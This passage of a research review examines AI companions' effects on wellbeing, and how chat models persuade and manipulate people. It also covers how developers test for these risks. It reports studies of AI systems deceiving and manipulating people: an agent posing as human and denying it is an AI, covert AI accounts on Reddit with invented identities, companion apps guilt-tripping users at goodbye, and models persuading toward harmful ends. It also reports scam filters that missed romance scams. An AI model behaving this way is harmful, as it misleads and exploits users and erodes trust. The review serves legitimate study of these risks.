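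Cause and effect could also run the other way. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the follow-up survey, when they measured chatbot use and wellbeing again. Someone who lost a job or a partner during the year might have become unhappy, seen fewer people and turned to Character.AI for company. Initial chatbot use did not directly predict wellbeing a year later.

Dropout is another concern. About 60% of the original participants had left Prolific by the time of the second survey, and heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this, but the adjustment is only as reliable as its assumptions about why people left.

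A study in *Psychological Science*, covered by 404 Media, surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. Those who said they used chatbots more were also lonelier.

### Who develops problematic use

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with participants in an earlier five-week trial. Some had talked to an assistant about personal struggles and stress for at least 10 minutes a day, and had become more attached to it without reporting more dependence. A year later, 114 participants completed a survey on problematic use, meaning use that they found hard to control and that interfered with other parts of their lives.

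People who reported stronger motives for using AI had higher scores a year later. This applied to all four motives in the survey: escape, company, entertainment and getting things done. Using AI to manage feelings and difficulties accounted for most of the link, and how often people used it accounted for less. Even those who had started for practical reasons seemed to be at risk if they had come to use AI for emotional support.

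The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The questionnaire on problematic use includes a question about whether people turn to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to the definition of emotional use. Some of the link may come from asking people nearly the same question twice. The researchers also measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may already have had the problem when they reported their motives.

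Of the personal characteristics examined, including loneliness, mental health and impulsivity, only age was reliably linked to problematic use. But a study of 114 people would often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.26, so the results don't rule out extra risk for lonely or depressed people.

### What surveys of volunteers cannot show

Surveys can show how people feel about an AI companion, but not how it affected them. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI for social purposes and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond. People with closer bonds were much more likely to say the relationship met their need for care and belonging, but the groups differed little in loneliness.

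Companions may satisfy a need in the moment without making people less lonely. But lonely people may also be more likely to seek a close bond with an AI. If a companion then reduced their loneliness to an average level, the survey would find no difference between them and everyone else. It could also find no difference if a companion made people lonelier but mostly attracted people with many friends.

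Surveys of current users leave out people who tried an AI companion, disliked it and stopped, and perhaps those who stopped because it had helped them. People who agree to be surveyed may also be more attached to their companion than other users are. Larger samples don't solve these problems. Following people over time helps to establish whether the companion use or the outcome came first, but something else that changed in their lives between surveys could still explain the result.

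### Losing a companion

Researchers can learn about users' attachment to a chatbot from how they react when the company changes it. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Users objected both times, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In both groups, the users who longed most for the old version tended to be those who had described the chatbot as a partner.

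In a related survey, Replika users said they would mourn their companion more than any other technology, brand or game character, with only a pet ranking higher. These are predictions, and people often predict their feelings badly. The Reddit posts record actual reactions, but only from people upset enough to write.

Companies usually present these changes as product updates, and some are meant to make a model safer, but a sudden change can hurt the people who depend on the model most. A company that wants to make its model less relationship-seeking may therefore need to change it gradually or warn users first, though none of these studies tested whether that would help.

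### Vulnerable users

The trials provide the least evidence about the people who may be at greatest risk. Kirk and colleagues recruited adults from the general population and gave them a button to report harm, which participants used only for technical problems. The researchers acknowledge that vulnerable users may be harmed in ways their trial could not detect, and mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users.

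Suppose talking to a companion chatbot contributed to a crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,000 people would probably contain no such case. But among a hundred million users there would be 10,000 cases, and researchers would need reports from companies, clinicians and emergency services to find them.

Less is known about teenagers, because the trials by Kirk and colleagues and the Character.AI survey included only adults. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and a third had chosen to talk to one instead of a person about something important or serious. He suggests that teenagers may find it harder to leave a companion that appears upset because their sensitivity to others develops before their impulse control. He also suggests that older people who have lost a partner or a pet may be vulnerable because they have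 fewer others to care for. He has not yet tested either idea directly.

In users' own accounts, comfort and dependence can develop together. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users of companion chatbots who confided in them, felt supported and then turned to them more and more. One felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. We can't tell from such an account whether the chatbot had replaced other people in the user's life or whether they were already absent.

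In a study that De Freitas cites, 3% of users of the companion app Replika reported that it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers can't know what those people would otherwise have done. But if even some of the reports are accurate, abruptly removing a companion from someone in distress could also be dangerous.

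## Can trust built in conversation be used to exploit people?

A chat model can change a stranger's opinion in 15 minutes, and people who talk to a friendly model for a month become somewhat attached to it. Researchers know much less about whether that attachment makes them easier to influence.

The largest persuasion trials can't show whether trust built in conversation can be used to exploit people, because Hackenburg and colleagues paired participants with models they had no prior relationship with. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to the same model for a month, but they are reporting the persuasion results separately.

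A direct test would have the same model make the same request to everyone and vary only what came before. Suppose a model advises Ines, the bakery owner, to sign a three-year contract with a flour supplier. Half the people in her position have talked to the model every evening for a month, and the other half meet it that day. Then

effect of the bond = share who sign after a month − share who sign on the first day

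A bond could raise this number because Ines has stopped checking the model's claims, because it has information about her worries, or because she doesn't want to disappoint it. The bond could also lower the number, since after a month she may have learned where the model makes mistakes, and a sales pitch from a familiar adviser might put her on guard. The flood-barrier experiment weakly suggests that a bond could lower it, since people with more emotional trust in the assistant were persuaded less, after adjusting for their trust in its competence.

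### How romance scammers use chat models

Romance-baiting scammers clearly believe that a bond helps them exploit people. An operator befriends a stranger by text message and keeps up the friendship or romance for weeks or months. Then a more senior colleague steers the victim towards a fake investment platform.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, along with 5 victims. Most of the workers were human trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to send the messages.

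Scam syndicates probably wouldn't spend weeks on each victim if it weren't profitable, but this is weak evidence that the bond itself causes people to hand over money. Operators also drop anyone who replies rarely, has little money or stays doubtful, so the people left when the request comes might have been the easiest to persuade from the start.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. Nobody described a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so the unanimous answers don't mean that every scam operation uses ChatGPT.

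Gressel and colleagues argue that models could take over most scam work, because 87% of the staff do scripted text conversations. That figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of scam labour in general.

AI companies' threat reports describe similar uses. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts that had used the model to translate and write comments, apparently for a romance and investment scam in Cambodia. In August 2025, Anthropic described a bot on the messaging app Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that offered Claude and other models to help people write messages for romance scams. In both cases, people directed the deception and used the model as a writing assistant. Companies know only about the misuse they detect on their own products and choose which cases to publish, so these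 reports can't show how common such misuse is.

### A week of messages with a hidden model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build the trust that a scam needs. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would message two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the researchers had designed to text like a person and deny being an AI.

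Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Both partners tried to build a platonic friendship by following the same general plan, which the researchers had based on real scams. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about trust, and the researchers told them about the deception.

Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did what the model asked and 18% did what the human partner asked. The model also scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), how connected people felt (p = 0.020) and the combined trust score (p = 0.007). Its scores for reliability and trust in online communication were also higher, but those differences could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085).

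Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, more than twice as many as to the human partner. Several described the model as attentive and a good listener. Some briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations, even when it forgot a participant's name.

Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The differences may also have been easy to notice all along, but people who had been promised two human partners had little reason to think about them.

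### How much can 22 people show?

The percentages represent about ten and four people. With a sample of 22, the 95% intervals overlap, running from roughly 27% to 65% for the model and from 7% to 39% for the human partners.

Gressel and colleagues report p-values for trust but not for compliance, though the possible range can be calculated. Every participant talked with both the human and the model, so only people who complied with one but not the other affect the comparison. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the model, six people complied only with the model and none only with the human, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. If none of the four complied with the model, the split is ten to four and the p-value is about 0.18. Only the first case meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

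Dropout makes the result even less certain. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study withdrew because of the time it took or a lack of interest. If none of those 10 would have installed either app, the rates would be 31% and 13%.

The model and the human partners also made different requests, each with its own pretext. The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, and some participants may have found one app more useful. The human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have months of practice and are under far more pressure, so the study may overstate a model's advantage over them.

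Above all, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bond. Everyone received the request on the seventh day, so nobody knows how many would have installed the app on the first day. Models also persuade strangers better than people do, so the model might have outperformed people without any bond. Participants rated their trust at the end, so the request could have affected the ratings.

The study shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a human identity for a week with mostly well-educated participants who did not expect an AI, and that some of them then did what it asked. Gressel and colleagues call this an initial demonstration, but *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) presents the 46% and 18% figures as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators, in a passage that doesn't mention the sample size.

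### Why the filters missed the scam

Gressel and colleagues then tested three tools that developers can use to screen messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. The team had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations resembling the early stages of a romance scam, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

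| Share of conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance conversations and found that every flag was a false alarm, so they put the detection rate at 0%. In one case, a tool had mistaken a friendly joke for harassment.

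Two of the tools look for abusive language, so they missed the other scams as well. Llama Guard recognises the threats and demands for money in a tax scam, but a romance scam may contain neither until its final stage. The early messages contain questions about someone's day and sympathy for their problems, as a harmless companion app's would, so a filter that judges one message at a time has little to detect.

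Someone who runs a scam through a commercial model may leave other traces, such as dozens of similar conversations on one account. The researchers did not test systems that a company could use to look for those traces.

Researchers tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 would admit to being an AI when given the agent's instructions. They asked each model five direct questions, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

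### Emotional pressure at goodbye

Companion apps can take advantage of people's social habits even when users know they are talking to software. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Many of these apps earn more if people stay longer, and a goodbye signals that someone is about to leave.

They tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies themselves. Five of the apps used some form of emotional pressure in 37.4% of replies overall:

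- PolyBuzz, 59%
- Talkie, 57%
- Replika, 31%
- Character.ai, 26.5%
- Chai, 13.5%

The sixth app, Flourish, never did. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. Including Flourish lowers the overall share to 31%.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of cases, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other cases, the companion implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something left to say, or described physically holding the user back.

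De Freitas and colleagues see these replies as a way to keep users engaged, but the test can't show that a company intended them. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which other users had written. A clingy character may behave that way because its author wanted a dramatic story. Flourish, unlike the other apps, does show that a companion app can work without such replies.

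In data from three other sources, including Flourish, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. At those rates, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include this kind of pressure. The share would be higher for the most engaged users, who said goodbye in more than half of their longest conversations.

### Does the pressure keep people talking?

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People could then leave or continue for up to 10 minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

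| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

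Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages sent, and the ratio is so large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost none. The strongest tactic added 82 seconds to the conversation.

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and the researchers linked the extra messages after the other replies partly to anger. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. Some reassured the companion or offered to talk later, much as the students in the 1990s were polite to a computer that had tutored them.

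The hint also carried the least risk for a company. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were no more likely to say they would quit the app. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to need the user or described restraining them provoked a much stronger reaction. A company that responded only to complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to remove the most effective tactic.

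Participants were in a paid study, and some may have thought replying was part of the task. A minute and a half of extra conversation is a small harm on its own. The experiments did not follow people over time, so they can't show whether repeated pressure leads to heavier use or drives people away.

### Five minutes or fifteen

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether more prior conversation made the pressure more effective. People talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and it replied with either a neutral farewell or the hint.

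The hint again kept people talking, but it worked about equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. The estimated interaction between conversation length and the hint's effect was close to zero for time, messages and words.

This comes closer to testing the effect of a bond than the scam study does, because the researchers randomly assigned the amount of prior contact and kept the tactic the same. But ten extra minutes with a companion is very little time to build a relationship. They also tested only the hint, which relies on curiosity, and a stranger can make someone curious. A plea that relies on guilt might work much better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and found no sign that guilt kept people talking in their one-off sessions.

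So a bond is not necessary for this kind of influence, and it remains open whether one would make it stronger.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

People can also trust someone they have no relationship with because of who that person claims to be. Researchers at the University of Zurich took advantage of this in an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they award its author a symbol called a delta.

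From November 2024 to March 2025, AI-run accounts posted comments on a Reddit forum without disclosing that they were AI. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the number of comments at 1,783. According to the forum's moderators, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts variously posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

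The researchers' preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these results:

| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Model with only the post to go on | 17% |
| Model that also had the person's inferred age, gender, politics and other details | 18% |
| Model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The personal details, which another model had guessed from people's earlier posts, made almost no difference, as in the UK experiments.

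The comparison with human users is less reliable. Each model comment was chosen from 16 drafts, while the human average includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people tended to delete posts after discussions that annoyed them, the remaining ones would make the models look more persuasive. The write-up also doesn't mention the invented identities, so readers can't tell how much of the models' success came from their arguments and how much from false personal testimony.

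The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and made it public in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Swissinfo reports that a university ethics committee had considered the plan a year earlier, as one of four proposed studies. The university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important.

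Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the researchers dropped the study. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, wrote on the social network Bluesky that the forum had been harmed because its members could no longer be sure they were arguing with people.

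### Influence operations that talk back

The Zurich accounts mostly posted single comments, and the researchers said that no user ever suspected an AI. A political campaign or foreign government could go further and have a model answer each person privately for weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for text conversations with the public.

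There is little public evidence of how well trust built in conversation can be used to exploit people. Most of the influence operations OpenAI described in 2025 used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments, and OpenAI judged that few of the operations reached many real people. Private conversations would be harder for outsiders to detect or study. Any reader of a public thread can challenge a false claim or report a suspicious account, but in a private chat only the target and whoever runs the service can do so.

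## How do developers test for harmful persuasion and dependence before release?

Outsiders can rarely see a private conversation between a person and a chat model, so a lot depends on what developers check before release. Many developers describe part of this work in a safety framework, a document that lists abilities that could make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by an organisation that tests advanced models, counts twelve developers with such a document. These developers disagree about whether the frameworks should cover persuasion.

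### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a risk that could stop a release. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in each category and promised to release only those that, with safeguards in place, rated medium or lower. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

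Version 2, published on 15 April 2025 as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer tracks persuasion. It tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm
- measurable
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021
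- instantaneous or irremediable

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not explain which ones it fails. It also wrote that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It left persuasion off a second list of five abilities that do not meet the criteria but that it still wants to study because they might cause severe harm.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company deals with persuasion through its written rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It can do all of this without measuring how persuasive a new model is, though OpenAI says it continues to study its models' persuasive and relational abilities.

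Google moved in the opposite direction five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

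The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this level but calls it exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. If a model reached the level, Google would have to write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and its internal reviewers would have to accept it before Google released the model externally. The reviewers could consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

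Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of a manipulative model, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and people could defend themselves against it. OpenAI used a similar argument to drop this risk category altogether.

Other developers' policies also differ on persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes persuasion and manipulation among seven risks, each with a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for an intolerable level. In its 2024 policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said the ability was not yet understood well enough for it to make a commitment. Meta's February 2025 framework, which OpenAI says influenced its own five criteria, focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological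 weapons.

### Human judges and simulated listeners

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways of testing persuasion and who plays the listener in each.

For its ChangeMyView test, OpenAI took posts from the Reddit forum of that name, had models write replies, and asked people to judge how persuasive these were compared with replies by forum users. A score at the 80th percentile means a model's reply beats a randomly chosen human reply about 80% of the time. This test costs much less than an experiment with conversations, but it measures how persuasive a text seems to the judges, not whether it changes anyone's mind. In a 2024 study by Anthropic, people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument by a model or a person, which measures persuasion more directly. The model can't respond to the reader in either test,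 so neither captures the advantage that conversations had over written messages in the UK experiments.

OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests use a second model in place of a human listener. In MakeMePay, the model being tested tries to get the other to donate money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other to say a particular word without revealing its aim. A developer can run these tests on every new version and compare the scores. But the listener model has no real money to lose, and simulated listeners can react very differently from people.

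### Testing whether a model will try

Kowal and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and elsewhere built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test whether a model will try to talk someone into something harmful, whether or not it succeeds. They argue that a failed attempt still matters because the same message might work on someone more vulnerable, or succeed occasionally when a model sends it to thousands of people.

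The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as violence. The software instructs the model being tested to persuade a user of one statement. A second model plays the user, starting with a belief in the statement of between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade. Then

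attempt rate = messages that try to persuade / all messages judged

The third model has to distinguish persuasion from discussion. GPT-4o-mini's argument that hitting strangers with a wrench could be a "wake-up call" for a complacent public counted as an attempt to persuade. Another model was supposed to promote luring minors with fake profiles but instead described how the police use such profiles in sting operations, so its response did not count.

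In the 2025 results, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the plainly harmful cases. The same kinds of model refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, so a safety test with only direct requests would have missed the problem.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful topics. But both refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of the harmful requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35%.

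The result for Gemini depends heavily on the settings. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the task as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, the rate was 75%. The rate was about 90% with the model's reasoning set to low and about 25% with it set to high. The rate at high reasoning is below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so Gemini worsened in some configurations but perhaps not all.

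A low attempt rate also protects less than it seems to. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each try is independent, someone who sends the same request 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of getting at least one persuasive reply. Kowal and colleagues also note that they tested whether models obey an explicit instruction. A model that built up trust over weeks in order to influence someone later could pass their test.

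### Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google mainly tests a model's ability to manipulate people. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific. Of them, 421 talked to a model that had instructions to win them over to a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments for or against the position. Google compared how many people in each group changed their views, donated to a related cause or signed a petition.

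It reported the results as odds ratios. Suppose 210 of the people who talked to the model began on the opposite side and 42 switched, while 10 of 95 switched after reading the cards. The odds ratio is

(42 / 168) / (10 / 85) ≈ 2.1

so the odds of switching are about twice as high with the model. With so few people, though, the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.4.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the new model was not near the threshold for a closer review. In a separate automated test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when instructed only to help the user reach a decision. Google said it saw no evidence that this made the model more effective.

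Kowal and colleagues object that the study was too small to support that conclusion. On one measure, the odds of a change in belief were more than twice as high with the new model as with the old one, but the error bars covered almost the whole chart. They think Gemini 3 Pro was probably more persuasive. In the invented example, too, a model with twice the odds ratio of another would not differ significantly from it. It is therefore unclear whether persuasiveness rose. A developer that has to show a model is safe needs a study large enough to detect an increase that would matter.

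Outside testers hired by Google also examined an early version, using about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Google reports that the rate of overtly harmful replies was low. A few months later, FAR.AI, working independently, found nearly total compliance on plainly harmful topics. Both results may be right, because the prompts and model versions differed, and asking for extremist material is not the same as instructing a model to persuade. Only FAR.AI's result is easy for others to check, because it released its code, while Google published only a short summary of the outside work and did not name the testers.

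### Ten thousand participants in three countries

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind representative as saying that the company had developed new tests with human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests in detail and extends them to nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

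The studies covered three subjects. On public policy, people could sign a petition or donate part of a £3 bonus (or the local equivalent) to charity. On finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake what appeared to be a real bonus on their plan. On health, they chose between two food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictional, and the researchers told people so afterwards.

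Participants either read cards or exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

| Subject | Existing belief grew stronger | Switched sides | Acted without paying | Gave up money |
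|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, the manipulative version most | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference | Both versions beat the cards |
| Health | The goal-only version did worse than the cards | The manipulative version did best | No clear difference | No clear difference |

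The model was least effective on health, perhaps because its safety training made it repetitive. People also rated it as less knowledgeable and less engaging on that subject. The cards worked unusually well, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews by other consumers, and this made the model look weaker by comparison.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% for the version that had only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy, so most of the change in opinion there probably came from ordinary argument. This fits the earlier evidence that facts persuade. The test doesn't isolate manipulation, because it counts people who changed their minds for good reasons as well as people whom the model misled. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure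 "persuasive efficacy".

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with more. The researchers did not assign the techniques at random, so these links may not be causal.

Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, but not in most comparisons between the UK and the US. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. A test on British survey-takers, like the one in Google's release report, is therefore a poor guide to how a product will affect users around the world.

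The large study compared Gemini 3 Pro with cards, not with an older model, so it doesn't settle the argument about the release report. But it found that the model, in both versions, used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real people. A developer who relied on simulation alone would have overestimated how often people encountered those techniques.

In a summary of the work, Google DeepMind (2026) argues that measuring both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds helps developers design better safeguards. Akbulut and colleagues think frequency also matters because an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails.

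### When a company tests again

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have new abilities or are substantially more capable, which it judges partly from model size and general benchmark scores. This policy makes sense for hacking or biology, where danger tends to grow with general ability.

Persuasion may not follow the same pattern. In the UK experiments, a later version of GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than an earlier one, although the two were probably the same size. Kowal and colleagues found that willingness to persuade on harmful topics rose and fell sharply from one Gemini Pro release to the next, with no overall trend. Google may also run lighter versions of its tests on updates, but general benchmarks are a weak signal for deciding when to run them.

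### Tests for dependence, flattery and human-like claims

Tests of persuasion don't cover dependence. Akbulut and colleagues left companionship, romance and mental health for future work. Participants in their studies had only one session each, although Google's critical level refers to changes "over the course of interactions".

Developers have tested flattery and dependence separately, and sometimes late. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of release because it flattered users too much. The company later said that its standard tests and trial users' ratings had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It then promised to add one.

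In October 2025 OpenAI said that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before release. It wrote a description of good and bad replies to people who seem too attached to ChatGPT, and an automated grader checked models' replies against that description in more than 1,000 difficult conversations. An updated GPT-5 complied in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the previous version.

The new model followed OpenAI's rules much more closely, according to OpenAI's own grader, but this doesn't show whether users became less dependent. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, reliance depended more on the subject of the conversations than on the model's manner, so a model could give acceptable replies every evening while someone came to need it more.

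Short tests can also miss the behaviour itself. Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench, a set of prompts used to test for flattery and for tactics that keep users talking, but it covers only one reply at a time. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues published a longer test for human-like behaviour, and Google adapted its method for Gemini 3 Pro. A simulated user talks to the model for several turns, and other models check the replies for 14 behaviours, such as claiming feelings or building a relationship. Most of these behaviours first appeared only after several turns. In an experiment with 1,101 people, the automated scores predicted how human the model seemed to participants.

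Even a conversation of several turns is far shorter than a month of use. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that a month-long experiment is feasible, but companies release new versions often. OpenAI cites frequent releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them. A deeper study of dependence would have to last for weeks, and OpenAI might have replaced the model before the results came in.

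### Arguments over a release threshold

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI but argues that OpenAI should still track it. He quotes the old definition of a critical model, which could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. If such a model is possible, a company would want to know before releasing it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), was more neutral, suggesting that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a question for society and regulators or handle it within its existing rules.

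The evidence in earlier sections supports OpenAI on some of its criteria. Most of the opinion change in the UK experiments faded within months, so it was neither instantaneous nor irremediable, and no experiment has shown anything close to thousands of deaths. But an election result or a suicide can't be reversed when an opinion fades. The "net new" criterion also covers scale and cost, and no campaign in 2021 could have held a million private conversations for the price of running a model.

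Severity and measurement are the harder problems. Researchers can measure a shift of 14 points on a rating scale, but they have no tested way to convert that into deaths or financial losses, and they can't ethically test this by trying to persuade people to commit terrorism. Google's critical level has the same problem, since its definition doesn't give a number for how large a change in belief counts as substantial. The level still requires Google to run the experiments and publish a conclusion that others can dispute, as FAR.AI did.

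## What safeguards do developers use in one-to-one chat, and do they work?

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its release thresholds, it said it would rely on other protections, including rules for users and investigations of misuse. Most large developers now combine written rules, training, product features and account monitoring. They describe these measures in detail but publish little about how well they work, and most of the figures come from the developers themselves.

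### Rules on campaigning, impersonation and scams

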